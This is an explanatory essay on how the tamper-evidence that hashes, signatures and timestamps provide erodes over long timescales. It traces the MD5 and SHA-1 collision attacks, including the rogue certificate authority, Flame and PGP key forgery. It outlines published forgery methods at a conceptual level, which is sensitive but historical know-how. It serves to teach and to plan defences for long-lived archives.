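# The decay of cryptographic guarantees over long timescales

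## What hashes, signatures and timestamps promise

Hash functions and digital signatures are the standard cryptographic tools for detecting changes to stored data. Both depend on certain computations being impractical, and every so often somebody finds a fast way to do one of them. That risk is small over a year or two but hard to ignore over centuries. Some records have to last that long, including land titles, treaties, the files on buried nuclear waste, and perhaps one day the stored goals of an AI system that runs for generations.

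In 2326, a court might need to know whether a digital file of a charitable trust's deed contains the text the founder signed in 2026. Many people will have held the file by then, some of them with a reason to change a clause. Cryptography can provide tamper-evidence, which means that the court can detect a change, but it cannot stop anyone from making one.

### Digests and collisions

A hash function is a public procedure that turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called the digest. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256 bits (64 hexadecimal characters) whether the input is a one-page deed or a film library. Changing a single comma in the deed produces a digest with no visible relation to the old one. So the trust could print the digest in a newspaper in 2026, and the court could hash its own copy of the deed and compare. The digest needs to be kept somewhere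 safe and separate from the file, because if both are on the same disk, whoever edits the file can recompute the digest and replace the old one.

A match is very strong evidence but not a logical proof. There are only 2^256 possible digests and far more possible files, so different files with the same digest certainly exist, and everything turns on how hard they are to find. Dang (2012), in *Recommendation for Applications Using Approved Hash Algorithms*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, lists three things that ought to be infeasible to find:

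- a preimage: an input that produces a given digest, when the attacker has only the digest;
- a second preimage: a different input with the same digest as an existing file that the attacker did not prepare;
- a collision: any two different inputs with the same digest, where the attacker chooses both.

*Cryptographic Hash-Function Basics* (Rogaway and Shrimpton, 2004) gives seven formal definitions for these three ideas, which are less precise than they look. For the deed, though, the practical difference is who is cheating and when. Someone who wants to replace the file in 2150 needs a second preimage. The lawyer who drafts it in 2026 needs only a collision. He can prepare two deeds with the same digest, show the founder the honest one and keep the other for later. A chosen-prefix collision would suit him best, in which the two files begin with different, meaningful content that he picked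 in advance.

### What blind guessing costs

An attacker can search for matching files by guessing, without understanding how the hash function works. With an n-bit digest, each trial file has one chance in 2^n of matching a particular digest, so finding a preimage or a second preimage takes about 2^n trials. Finding a collision takes far fewer trials, because the two files can share any digest.

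In a class of 30 pupils, the chance that somebody's birthday falls on a given date is about 8%, but the chance that at least two pupils share a birthday is about 70%, because 30 pupils make 435 pairs. The same arithmetic applies to a toy hash function with a 16-bit digest, which has 65,536 possible values. If the forger hashes 300 files, the chance that one of them matches the founder's deed is 300/65,536, less than half a percent. But 300 files make 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/65,536. The expected number of matching pairs is 0.68, and the chance of at least one is roughly 1 − e^(−0.68), or about 50%.

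In general, k files make about k²/2 pairs, so the expected number of matches is about k²/2^(n+1), which reaches one when k is around 1.4 × 2^(n/2). Stevens, in *A Survey of Chosen-Prefix Collision Attacks*, gives the exact average number of hashes before the first match as √(π/2) × 2^(n/2), which is 321 for the toy function. The constant hardly matters at real sizes, so cryptographers just say 2^(n/2) and call it the birthday bound.

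An algorithm has a security level of n bits if the best known attack takes about 2^n basic operations. SHA-256 offers 128 bits against collisions and 256 bits against preimages. According to NIST's *Hash Functions* page, its level against second preimages drops as the existing file gets longer, by the base-2 logarithm of the number of 512-bit blocks in the file. A one-gigabyte file has about 2^24 blocks, so the level is about 232 bits, which is still high enough not to be a concern. The newer SHA3-256 does not have this problem.

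### Signatures, keys and certificates

A digest alone doesn't identify its author, and a newspaper is an awkward place to keep one. A digital signature addresses both problems. The founder has a private key that she keeps secret and a matching public key that anyone may have. Her software hashes the deed and computes the signature from the digest and the private key. The court hashes its copy of the deed and uses the public key to check that digest against the signature.

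The signature therefore covers the file's digest, or hash, and not the file itself. If two files have the same digest, any signature on one is also valid on the other, which a dishonest lawyer can exploit. The University of Southampton's *Digital Signatures* describes how one party to a house sale pads a fair contract and an unfair one with spaces, punctuation and florid legal phrases until a version of one has the same hash as a version of the other. If the digest has 128 bits, 64 places where a space may or may not be doubled yield 2^64 versions of each contract. Those make 2^128 pairs, of which about one should match.

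The victim in the house sale can defend himself by producing the fair contract and showing that his signature fits that one too. On the Southampton account, the real damage is to trust in the signature system. After three hundred years, even the victim's defence may be gone, because the founder is dead, the honest deed may have vanished, and the court has only one file, with a valid signature.

Dang describes a partial remedy called randomised hashing, in which the signer mixes fresh random bits into the document before hashing it, so that a drafter cannot work out a colliding pair beforehand. This protects the founder from her lawyer, but it does not protect the court from a dishonest founder, because she chooses the random bits.

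A signature is only as strong as the weaker of its hash function and its signing algorithm. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), a draft revision, gives the example of SHA-256 combined with a signing algorithm rated at 256 bits. The pair provides only 128 bits of security because SHA-256 provides only 128 bits against collisions. The signing algorithm in the example is post-quantum, meaning it is designed to resist attackers with large quantum computers, but that does not raise the limit.

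An attacker might also calculate the private key from the public one, or steal it. Theft is the more common worry, and NIST bases its suggested key lifetimes more on the risk of unauthorised access than on the strength of the algorithms. It suggests that owners use a private signing key for about one to three years and then destroy it. The public key can still be used to check old signatures, but the deed has to last a hundred times as long as a three-year signing period.

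The court also needs to know whose public key it has. An organisation called a certification authority can confirm this by signing a certificate, a statement that a given public key belongs to a given person. Each certificate has a start date and an end date. If the matching private key leaks before the end date, the authority revokes the certificate by publishing a notice that nobody should rely on it any more.

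Expiry and revocation limit the damage from a stolen key, but they create a problem for archives. A thief with the founder's key can sign a new deed today and date it 2026. Once the key has leaked, every signature made with it is suspect, including the honest ones, because the court has no reliable date for any of them. Maniatis, Giuli and Baker, in *Enabling the Long-Term Archival of Signed Documents through Time Stamping*, point out that a signer who regrets a contract can also disown her signature by claiming that her key had leaked. They add that certification authorities come and go, and that an authority typically signs its own certificate, so the court's starting point for checking signatures also ages.

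### Timestamps

A timestamp is signed or published evidence that a digest existed by a given date. The evidence usually comes from a trusted timestamping authority. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) standardised this arrangement. The founder's software sends the authority a digest. The authority adds the time and a serial number, signs the result with a key reserved for timestamping, and returns the signed timestamp. It never sees the deed, so the deed stays confidential, and the authority can vouch for the deed's age but not its contents.

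To date a signature, the founder sends the digest of the signature itself within minutes or hours of signing. The court can then run the checks that Adams and colleagues lay out. It verifies the timestamp, confirms that it belongs to this signature, and checks that its date falls within the validity period of the founder's certificate. If the authority revoked that certificate, the revocation must be later than the timestamp. If these checks pass, the signature counts as valid even though the certificate expired centuries ago. A thief who steals the key in 2030 can still sign a false deed, but cannot get a timestamp for 2026.

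This moves the problem to the timestamping authority, which has its own key. If that key leaks, nobody can trust any timestamp made with it, unless the authority kept a log of what it issued or the founder also obtained a timestamp from a different authority. Even a long key that never leaks has a limited life. Archives therefore renew timestamps by adding a new one, made with sound algorithms, while the old ones are still trustworthy. They keep the growing chain as an evidence record.

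Publishing timestamp values reduces reliance on the authority's honesty. Maniatis and colleagues describe services that compute each timestamp partly from the one before it and print the latest value in a newspaper, typically once a week. The values printed before and after a document is timestamped then prevent a dishonest service from misdating it by more than a few days, though the court would have to find the newspapers to check them.

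### One timestamp for many files

An archive can cover a million files with one timestamp by building a hash tree, which combines many digests into one root digest. For example, the trust might have four files: the deed A, the accounts B, a map C and the minutes D. H denotes the hash function.

1. Hash each file to get four digests, a, b, c and d.
2. Join a and b end to end and hash the result: ab = H(a, b). Do the same for the other pair: cd = H(c, d).
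3. Hash those two together: root = H(ab, cd).
4. Get one timestamp for the root.

To prove in 2326 that the map is genuine, the trust needs the map, the timestamp and two digests, d and ab. The court hashes the map to get c, combines c with d to get cd, combines ab with cd to get the root, and compares that root with the one in the timestamp. If anyone has redrawn a boundary, c will be different, and so will cd and the root. The court doesn't need to see the accounts, the minutes or the deed.

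The saving grows with the size of the archive. A tree that joins digests in pairs needs only 20 extra digests, or 640 bytes with SHA-256, to prove that one file among a million is included. *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007), the internet standard that uses such trees for archives, notes that deleting one file does not affect the proof for the rest. The drawback is that a hash function weak enough to let a forger swap the map is equally weak for every other file in the tree. To make the swap, the forger needs a second preimage at any one point on the path from c to the root.

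### Cheaper computing and new shortcuts

NIST calls the time during which an algorithm protects data its security lifetime. It gives two main reasons why this may be shorter than projected, which are unexpected growth in processing power and newly discovered weaknesses. These two causes behave so differently that planning for them together is a mistake.

Cheaper computing weakens a hash gradually. If 2^64 operations are affordable today and the cost of an operation halves every two years indefinitely, an assumption that favors the attacker, each halving removes one bit of security. Collisions in SHA-256 would become affordable after 64 halvings, around 2154. Second preimages for a short file would take 192 halvings, until around 2410, so the deed would stay safe beyond its 300 years. Collisions in 2154 would not threaten the deed either, provided the court can be sure that its digest dates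 from 2026, because a collision only helps someone who prepares both files before the signing. A longer digest would widen the margin, with two extra bits needed for each additional bit of collision resistance.

No such schedule applies to shortcuts, which are methods that beat blind guessing. MD5, an older hash function with a 128-bit digest, should have needed 2^64 operations for a collision. According to Stevens's historical table, the easiest kind of collision took 2^40 operations in 2004 and 2^16 by 2009. At one halving every two years, that drop of 48 bits would have taken 96 years. It took about five, and none of it came from faster hardware. Shor's algorithm, which would let a large quantum computer break today's RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, is a mixed case because the shortcut has been public since the 1990s, but the development of the machine still has to be forecast.

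Someone who finds a shortcut for breaking an algorithm doesn't have to announce it, so the people who rely on the algorithm may not know it is broken. Gondrom and colleagues warn that the public may learn only later that an algorithm had lost its strength. An undisclosed attack of this kind is probably the worst case for an archive, because renewal has to happen before the break.

It is hard even to state a theorem that would rule out shortcuts for finding collisions in a fixed hash function. Some colliding pair exists, so a very short program that immediately prints it also exists, though nobody knows how to write it. Stevens concludes that collision resistance has to remain an informal property, meaning that no known algorithm finds collisions faster than the birthday search. "SHA-256 is secure" therefore describes what people know at a given date.

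All of this is computational security, which assumes limits on what the attacker can compute. Information-theoretic security assumes no such limits, so better algorithms cannot weaken it. For example, suppose the founder and the court share two secret numbers, s and t, each chosen at random from 0 to p − 1, where p is a large prime. The founder encodes her message as a number m in the same range and attaches the tag s × m + t, keeping only the remainder after division by p. A forger who sees m and its tag can rule out most pairs (s, t), but exactly p pairs still fit, all equally likely, and each gives a different tag for any other message. His chance of forging is therefore 1 in p, regardless of his computing power or mathematical skill. The scheme has severe drawbacks for an archive. The secret is safe for only one message, the court must keep it hidden for 300 years, and anyone who can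 check the tag can also forge one. A hash function whose output is shorter than its input can never meet this standard for collisions, because collisions exist and an attacker with unlimited computing power would find them.

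## How MD5 was broken and then used to forge signatures

Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, designed MD5 in 1991 for hashing large files before signing. It succeeded his MD4, a very fast hash function that people were perhaps adopting before anyone had examined it enough. Rivest (1992), in *The MD5 Message-Digest Algorithm*, conjectured that finding a collision would take about 2^64 operations and finding a preimage about 2^128. Blind guessing against a 128-bit digest takes that many operations, so he was assuming that no useful shortcut existed. His conjecture has more or less held for preimages but failed completely for collisions, which at least two groups have used to forge signatures that ordinary computers accepted.

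### A chain of blocks

MD5 uses the Merkle–Damgård construction, named after the cryptographers Ralph Merkle and Ivan Damgård. The software pads the file, adds the file's length and cuts the result into blocks of 512 bits. It also keeps a running value of 128 bits, the state, which starts from a fixed public constant. A routine called the compression function, f, combines the state with the next block to give a new state:

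new state = f(old state, next block)

The state after the last block is the digest.

Earlier blocks affect later ones only through MD5's 128-bit internal state. So once two files of the same length reach the same state at the end of a block, anyone can add any ending to both, and their digests will match as long as the ending is the same. A forger can therefore find a collision in a few hundred bytes of meaningless data and write the rest of the document afterwards, provided it is identical in both versions.

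Merkle and Damgård proved that, in their design, if nobody can find collisions in f, nobody can find them in the whole hash function either, so cryptanalysts concentrated on f. In MD5, f treats the state as four 32-bit words and the block as sixteen, and runs 64 steps in four rounds. Each step changes one state word using additions, a bitwise logical function, a left rotation and one word of the block. Every round uses all sixteen block words, each time in a different order.

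### The warnings of 1993 and 1996

The first damage to f came within two years. *Collisions for the compression function of MD5* (den Boer and Bosselaers, 1994), first presented at a conference in 1993, described a program that finds two different starting states for which the same block gives the same output. The program took about four minutes on a 33 MHz PC. These collisions could not be used to forge anything, because MD5 always starts from the same constant. But the theorem no longer applied to MD5, since its premise was false.

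Hans Dobbertin of the German Information Security Agency got much closer. In *The Status of MD5 After a Recent Attack* (1996), he reported two different blocks that lead from the same starting state to the same output. The blocks differed in only one of their sixteen words, and the search took about ten hours on a Pentium PC. His calculation produced its own starting state, so he still had to find a collision that began from MD5's fixed one. He expected that more hard work would achieve this.

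Dobbertin advised people to stop building MD5 into signature schemes and to use SHA-1 or RIPEMD-160 instead. He said MD5 could still serve as a one-way function, where an attacker needs a preimage, and that his attack did not affect HMAC, a way of combining a hash function with a secret key. Thirty years later, his advice holds up well, except that SHA-1 has since been broken too. MD5 was then the most frequently implemented hash function in the world, and most of its users kept using it.

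### Making a difference cancel

In August 2004 the Chinese cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang presented collisions for MD5 itself at the Crypto conference. Each collision consisted of two pairs of blocks, and her method worked from any starting state, so a forger could place one in the middle of a document. She and Hongbo Yu published the details in 2005.

The technique is called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker works on two blocks at once, tracks the difference between them, and arranges for that difference to disappear, rather than hashing files at random and hoping for a match.

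1. She chooses a small difference between the two blocks, for example by adding fixed numbers to a few of the sixteen words.
2. She traces how the difference should travel through the 64 steps, and writes down the difference she wants in the state after each one. This plan is the differential path.
3. She works out which bits of the state must be 0 or 1 for the plan to succeed.
4. She searches for a pair of blocks that meets these conditions. At the end, a small known difference remains in the state.
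5. She repeats the process with a second pair of blocks, whose path removes the remaining difference.

*Short Chosen-Prefix Collisions for MD5 and the Creation of a Rogue CA*, by Stevens, Sotirov and colleagues, presents a later refinement of Wang's path in which two differences cancel. One block word, used at the third step of the third round, has 2^15 added to it. That step rotates the bits by 16 places, which turns the difference into 2^31. At the next step, a difference of 2^31 enters twice, once from the state and once from another block word. The sum is 2^32, which is zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so the step adds no new disturbance.

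The conditions come from MD5's logical functions. The first-round function takes three state words, X, Y and Z. At each bit position, it selects the bit from Y if X has a 1 there and the bit from Z if X has a 0. If Y differs between the two calculations at some position and that difference must vanish, X must have a 0 there. A random block would satisfy this condition half the time, but a whole path has a few hundred such conditions, so a random block would almost never satisfy them all.

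Wang's attack is fast because the attacker needs luck for only a few of the conditions. Each block word enters the first round exactly once, so the attacker can choose the state after each of those sixteen steps and solve for the block word that produces it. She can meet some conditions in the second round by similar adjustments. In the version by Stevens and colleagues, the last 35 steps go as planned about once in 2^14.5 attempts, or one in 23,000. Finding two pairs of blocks then takes about 2^16 calls to f in total. The amount of work depends on the number of conditions left to chance, and hardly at all on the length of the digest.

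### Collisions between chosen beginnings

Wang's collisions were hard to use for forgery because the two files had to be identical up to the collision, and the colliding blocks looked like random noise. In 2005 Arjen Lenstra, Benne de Weger and Wang hid such blocks inside the public keys of two certificates, where they attracted no attention because keys look random anyway. But both certificates had to name the same person, so a forger had little to gain.

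The founder's lawyer would want two deeds that begin differently. In 2007, *Chosen-prefix Collisions for MD5 and Colliding X.509 Certificates for Different Identities*, by Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger, presented the first method that could make such deeds collide. It combines the birthday search with Wang's kind of differential attack and is expected to take about 2^50 calls to f.

The lawyer first pads the two beginnings to the same length. Their MD5 states are unrelated, and making all 128 bits agree by a birthday search would take 2^64 hash computations. Instead, he tries short random strings after each beginning until the two states agree in their first word and differ by the same amount in each of the other three. This amounts to matching 96 bits, which takes about 2^48 computations. He then adds a series of near-collision blocks, pairs of blocks that each cancel part of the remaining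 difference. Every pair needs its own differential path, and the main advance of the 2007 work was a program that finds these paths automatically. After the last pair the states are equal, and because MD5 processes a message block by block, the hashes stay equal when he adds the same text to both documents.

### The rogue certificate authority

The 2007 method typically needed eleven pairs of near-collision blocks. Hiding that much data in a certificate required an 8,192-bit public key, but some certification authorities accepted no more than 2,048 bits. The attacker also had to predict the serial number and validity dates that the authority would put near the start of the certificate. Some authorities knowingly kept using MD5 because they thought these requirements made an attack too difficult. Others had apparently not noticed the danger.

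In July 2008, a team of seven researchers set out to see whether the obstacles were real. They collected about 30,000 website certificates from authorities that the Firefox browser trusted (Sotirov, Stevens et al., *MD5 considered harmful today*, 2008). Around 9,000 had MD5 signatures, and 97% of those came from one company, RapidSSL. RapidSSL issued each certificate exactly six seconds after the customer's final click and numbered its certificates in sequence.

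The team planned to buy an ordinary website certificate and transfer its signature to a second certificate that RapidSSL had never seen. The second certificate would make its holder a certification authority.

| Part | Website certificate, signed by RapidSSL | Rogue certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen beginning | Predicted serial number and dates, website's name | Rogue authority's name and key, marker "CA = TRUE" |
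| Collision data, 204 bytes | Part of the website's public key | Part of a comment field that browsers ignore |
| Common ending | Rest of the key, marker "CA = FALSE" | The same bytes, still inside the comment field |

The last row depends on the common-ending property. The rogue certificate also contains the marker RapidSSL uses to show that the holder is not an authority, but the marker is inside a comment, where browsers do not check for it.

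The 2,048-bit key had room for only three pairs of near-collision blocks, so the team needed a longer birthday search and a more flexible family of differential paths. They ran the search on a cluster of about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles in Lausanne, equivalent for this purpose to roughly 8,600 ordinary processor cores. One search took about 18 hours, and computing the three pairs of blocks took another 3 to 10 hours on a good PC. The whole calculation needed about 2^51 calls to f with the 30 gigabytes of memory available. Stevens and colleagues estimated that better tuning would reduce this to about 2^49.

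Predicting the serial number required little mathematics but repeated attempts. RapidSSL usually issued between 800 and 1,000 certificates from Thursday night to Sunday night. The team bought one on Thursday to learn the current number, aimed for a number about 1,000 higher, and spent Sunday evening buying more certificates to push the counter up to it. Attempts on the first three weekends failed, some because they missed by one second and others because another customer took the target number first. The fourth weekend's effort succeeded on 3 November 2008, by which time the team had spent $657 on certificates.

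With the rogue authority, the team could have impersonated any secure website, including sites whose own certificates used SHA-256, because a browser accepts a certificate from any authority it trusts. The rogue certificate would also have been hard to revoke, since it had no room for the web address where browsers look for revocation notices. As a precaution, the team gave it validity dates in August 2004 so that browsers would treat it as expired. They hid their identities until the announcement because they feared an injunction.

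They presented the work in Berlin on 30 December 2008. According to Stevens, all the affected authorities replaced MD5 with something better within hours. Make's *MD5 collision used to create a forged certificate authority* reported that the US government's computer emergency team told everyone to avoid MD5 "in any capacity". Make's writer also wondered who else might already have had the exploit, and for how long.

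### Flame

In May 2012 researchers identified Flame, espionage malware aimed at computers in the Middle East. Fillinger (2013) explains how it spread in *Reconstructing the Cryptanalytic Attack behind the Flame Malware*. Once Flame had infected one computer in a local network, it could reach the others through Windows Update, disguised as a security patch from Microsoft. Windows Update checks digital signatures to prevent this, but the fake patch's signature passed the check.

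Microsoft traced the problem to a service that issued software licensing certificates and still signed them with MD5. The attackers obtained one of these certificates and used a chosen-prefix collision to transfer its signature to a forged certificate that could sign Windows code. The forged certificate was valid from February 2010, more than a year after the Berlin demonstration and two years before Flame was discovered.

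Marc Stevens examined the forged certificate with software he had written to detect collision attacks from only one of the two colliding files. He found that the attackers had not used his own method, public since 2009, although he had first assumed they had. *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, by Fillinger and Stevens, reconstructs much of the attack from that one file. The attack used four near-collision blocks, with differential paths unlike any in the open literature, so somebody had developed a separate line of research on MD5 and kept it secret.

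In remarks published by Network Computing, the cryptographer Matt Blaze said he could think of no other case outside espionage and war in which attackers had used unpublished cryptanalysis in the field. He took this as further evidence that a large state was involved, although he would have expected an intelligence agency to hesitate to expose a new technique by putting it in malware.

Flame is therefore a documented but mild example of an undisclosed attack. It used a secret technique to exploit a weakness that had been public for years, and Microsoft could have removed the vulnerability without knowing the attackers' mathematics.

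### MD5 in 2024

Twenty years after Wang's announcement, many networks still relied on MD5 to control who could log in. Routers, internet providers and company VPNs use a protocol called RADIUS to ask a central server whether to let a user in. In the protocol's basic form, the server protects its answer with an MD5 hash of the answer followed by a secret it shares with the router. *RADIUS/UDP Considered Harmful* (Goldberg, Haller, Heninger and colleagues, 2024) showed how an attack named Blast-RADIUS lets someone on the connection between the router and the server turn a refusal into an acceptance.

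The attacker does not know the secret, but it comes last, so it serves as the common ending. She computes a chosen-prefix collision between a "reject" reply and an "accept" reply, and puts the collision data into a field of the request that the server copies into its reply. The server hashes its refusal with the secret appended, and the digest is also valid for her forged acceptance. She has to finish before the login attempt times out, so the team cut the collision search to less than five minutes. The immediate remedy was to require an HMAC on every message. That HMAC also uses MD5, which is acceptable because, as Dobbertin explained in 1996, a collision is not enough to break it.

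### What has not fallen

None of these forgeries produced a second preimage. In each case the attackers prepared both files, or could at least predict and influence what the signer would hash. Security researcher Rob Graham pointed out in January 2020 that nobody had yet made a different file to match an existing MD5 digest, according to *Another nail in the coffin for aging hashing algorithm*. The best published preimage attack on full MD5 still appears to be Yu Sasaki and Kazumaro Aoki's from 2009, which needs about 2^123.4 operations, compared with 2^128 for brute force.

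This margin is large but would not last until 2326. If an attacker can afford 2^64 operations today and the cost of computation halves every two years, 2^123.4 operations will become affordable in about 2145. Long files are less secure, as with SHA-256, because the chain structure gives an attacker a target at every block. A one-gigabyte file has roughly 104 bits of security against second preimages, so an attack on it would become affordable around 2106. Both dates assume that nobody finds a better shortcut. MD4 is a discouraging precedent. Its first collisions came in 1995, and Sotirov and colleagues note that a method for finding preimages followed.

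### How long withdrawal took

The warning to anyone who relied on MD5's collision resistance can reasonably be dated to Dobbertin's advice of 1996. The first public collisions came eight years after that advice and eleven years after den Boer and Bosselaers's work.

| Use of MD5 | Demonstrated or actual forgery | Withdrawal or repair | Years after the 1996 advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website certificates | November 2008 | From December 2008 | 12 |
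| Microsoft licensing certificates | By February 2010 | June 2012 | 16 |
| RADIUS replies | July 2024 | From July 2024, with MD5 kept inside HMAC | 28 |

Chosen-prefix collisions were published in May 2007, and a working forgery followed about eighteen months later. The certificate authorities that dropped MD5 within hours of the forgery's announcement could have done so at any time, but they had kept using it despite four years of published collisions. Microsoft's licensing service went on using MD5 for more than three years after the forgery was presented in Berlin.

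## How SHA-1 was broken and how well the date was forecast

Dobbertin recommended SHA-1 in 1996 as one of two replacements for MD5, and it resisted collisions for thirteen years after MD5 failed. NIST issued SHA-1 in 1995 with a 160-bit digest, so a collision should take about 2^80 operations. If computing costs halve every two years, random guessing would find one around 2058. A team published the first collision in 2017. SHA-1's users had twelve years' warning and, for the last five of those years, a forecast of what a collision would cost by given dates, so the case is a fair test of whether anyone can predict when a hash function will fail.

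### The attack of 2005

SHA-1 works much like MD5, but with a state of five 32-bit words and 80 steps per block. The main difference is that MD5 reuses the block's sixteen words in every round, whereas SHA-1 uses them once and then computes 64 more from them, each by combining four earlier words bit by bit and rotating the result by one place. An attacker who changes one bit of the block therefore also changes many later words, and cannot adjust them separately.

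SHA-1's 1993 predecessor, now called SHA-0, is identical except that it lacks the rotation. Without it, a difference in one bit position stays in that position, so an attacker has only 2^16 patterns of differences to examine, compared with as many as 2^512 in SHA-1. *The first collision for full SHA-1* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017) reports that the best attack on SHA-0 takes about 2^33.6 operations, which a decent smartphone can manage. The best attack on SHA-1 takes about 2^61, so the rotation has added about 27 bits of security.

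*Finding Collisions in the Full SHA-1* (Wang, Yin and Yu, 2005) described the first attack on all 80 steps of SHA-1 that is faster than a birthday search, which takes about 2^80 hash computations. The attack combines local collisions. In each one, the attacker flips one bit of a message word, which disturbs the state, and changes the next five words to cancel the disturbance. SHA-1's rule for computing later words forces many local collisions to occur together in a fixed pattern. After the first 20 steps, each local collision succeeds with a probability of about 1/8. A pattern with 27 or more local collisions after that point is no better than a birthday search, because (1/8)^27 is less than 2^-80.

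Earlier researchers had accepted only patterns that met three conditions, which made a differential path easy to build but left too many local collisions to attack the full function. Wang and colleagues dropped all three conditions and found patterns with as few as 25 local collisions. Without the conditions, they had to construct a very complicated path through the first steps, where the attacker has the most control. They estimated that the attack would take 2^68 operations for each of two pairs of blocks, or 2^69 in total.

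No one had the computing power for 2^69 operations in 2005, so the researchers tested the method on a version of SHA-1 cut to 58 steps and found a real collision in about 2^33 operations. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *SHA-1 Broken*, thought the result made SHA-1 unfit for digital signatures, though not for HMAC. In August 2005 he repeated a saying he attributed to the NSA, "Attacks always get better; they never get worse," in *New Cryptanalytic Results Against SHA-1*.

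### The two PDF files of 2017

Eight years later, in 2013, Marc Stevens published work that lowered the estimate to 2^61. In *Freestart collision for full SHA-1*, Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin (2015) then produced a collision for the compression function alone, using a starting state they chose. The computation took ten days on 64 graphics processors (GPUs), which can run many hash computations in parallel.

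Researchers at Google and CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics, announced the full collision, known as SHAttered, in February 2017. They found the first pair of blocks on ordinary processors in eight locations and the second, harder pair on GPUs. They were lucky with the second pair, which would typically have taken about 2.5 times as long. The whole computation took around 6,500 processor-years and 100 GPU-years, and a brute-force search would have taken 100,000 times as much work.

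Both files had to begin identically because this was not a chosen-prefix collision, but the team made them display different pages by exploiting how image files store comments. The shared beginning opens a PDF, starts a JPEG image inside it and then starts a comment, which image viewers skip. This beginning ends halfway through the number that gives the comment's length. The first byte of the colliding blocks completes the number, giving 383 bytes in one file and 371 in the other, so a viewer resumes reading at a different place in each file. The files' shared ending contains two pictures, arranged so that each place leads to a different one. The founder's lawyer could put scans of two deeds in that ending without computing a new collision.

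| Year | Result | Operations | Hardware | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Birthday search, by design | 2^80 | Never run | – |
| 2005 | Theoretical attack by Wang and colleagues | 2^69 | Run only for 58 of 80 steps | – |
| 2013 | Theoretical attack by Stevens | 2^61 | Not run in full | – |
| 2017 | First collision | 2^63.1 | 6,500 processor-years and 100 GPU-years | $110,000 to $560,000 for the GPU part, at Amazon's rental prices |
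| 2020 | Cheaper collision | 2^61.2 | 22 years on one GTX 970 GPU (estimate) | $11,000 (estimate) |
| 2020 | First chosen-prefix collision | 2^63.4 | 900 GTX 1060 GPUs for two months | $45,000 estimated, about $75,000 paid |

The exponents are not all in the same unit. GPUs are extremely fast at plain hashing but less efficient at collision searches, so the same attack counts as more operations when measured against a GPU's hashing speed. The 2013 method counts as 2^61 operations on an ordinary processor but 2^64.7 on the GTX 970, the reference card for the 2020 figures.

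### How a certification moved between PGP keys

The last two rows of the table come from *SHA-1 is a Shambles* (Leurent and Peyrin, 2020). Its chosen-prefix attack follows the same plan as the one on MD5, with a birthday search followed by a series of near-collision blocks. Leurent and Peyrin prepared a set of about 2^38 differences that such blocks could cancel. They also accepted any block that brought the two states closer, rather than deciding in advance which part of the difference each block should remove. As a result, finding a chosen-prefix collision took only about four times as much computation as finding an ordinary one.

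Leurent and Peyrin rented 900 gaming GPUs from late July to late September 2019. They say they paid more than their $45,000 estimate because GPU prices were higher at the time and they wasted some time on preparation. Each new block needed hours or days of manual work, during which the GPUs did nothing useful.

The attack targeted PGP, a system for signing and encrypting email. GnuPG is the main free program for using PGP. PGP users vouch for one another by signing each other's keys. To certify a key, the signer hashes the public key followed by its owner's name, then signs the result. If the owner adds a picture, the signer also hashes the key followed by the picture and signs that hash. The attacker, Bob, wants a certified key in the name of his victim, Alice.

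1. Bob computes a chosen-prefix collision between two short headers, one for a 6,144-bit key and the other for an 8,192-bit key. The collision data becomes the leading part of both keys.
2. He chooses a tiny picture for the shorter key, which will carry his own name. The longer key will carry Alice's.
3. He fills in the remaining digits of each key so that he knows its prime factors, and therefore its private key. This takes a few minutes of trying random primes.
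4. He makes all the bytes after the collision identical in the two files. In Bob's file they are the end of his key, the picture, and some junk after the marker that ends the picture. In the other file the same bytes are the rest of the longer key, followed by Alice's name.
5. He asks a third party to certify his key and picture. Typical JPEG viewers ignore whatever follows the end marker, so the signer sees only the picture.
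6. He copies the signature on the picture to the key in Alice's name. The hashes match, so the signature is valid there as well.

Bob can now sign documents as Alice, and anybody who trusts the third party will accept them. Her name comes after the collision, so he can use the same collision against any number of victims. The team that forged the RapidSSL certificate could not reuse a collision this way, because in a website certificate the name comes before the key. Leurent and Peyrin dated their demonstration keys far in the future to prevent misuse.

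### Gutmann's objection

Leurent and Peyrin concluded that SHA-1 signatures now offer "virtually no security in practice". Peter Gutmann (2020), in *Recent improvements on SHA-1 attacks*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, thought this too broad. He wrote that the conclusion holds where an attacker has two months and tens of thousands of dollars to prepare a forgery and can put arbitrary data into the message the victim signs. He said he wanted to show people with older products where the main risks were, not to play down the findings.

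He is right about live connections. When a server signs a login exchange, the attacker usually has a few seconds, or at most a few minutes, and Leurent and Peyrin themselves call such attacks far from practical. The objection is much weaker for stored documents. The founder's lawyer can take as long as he likes before the signing, a PDF has plenty of room for arbitrary data, and $45,000 is little compared with the value of many trusts.

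The same work also undermines the precaution of storing MD5 and SHA-1 digests side by side, which an archive might consider. Together the digests have 288 bits, so a collision in both should take about 2^144 operations. Leurent and Peyrin estimate that it would cost $720,000, using a method that Antoine Joux published in 2004. The attacker finds 64 successive SHA-1 collisions in the same file. Each offers a choice of two blocks, which gives 2^64 versions of the file with the same SHA-1 digest. A birthday search among these versions should find two that also share an MD5 digest. Older versions of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, relied on this pair of hashes.

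### Testing the 2012 price forecast

*When Will We See Collisions for SHA-1?* (Schneier, 2012) presents a calculation by Jesse Walker, a cryptographer at Intel. Walker assumed that the attack would stay at 2^60 operations and that each operation needed 2^14 processor cycles, for a total of 2^74 cycles. A server supplied 2^61 cycles a year, so a collision would take 2^13 server-years, which would cost $2.77 million at Amazon's rate of about $350 per server-year. Assuming that the price would halve every 18 months, he concluded that an organised crime syndicate could afford a collision by 2018 and that a university research project could by 2021.

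| Year | Walker's forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $700,000 | $75,000 to $120,000, estimated by the 2015 team |
| 2017 | $275,000 (interpolated) | $110,000 to $560,000, GPU part only |
| 2020 | $69,000 (interpolated) | $11,000 |
| 2021 | $43,000 | – |

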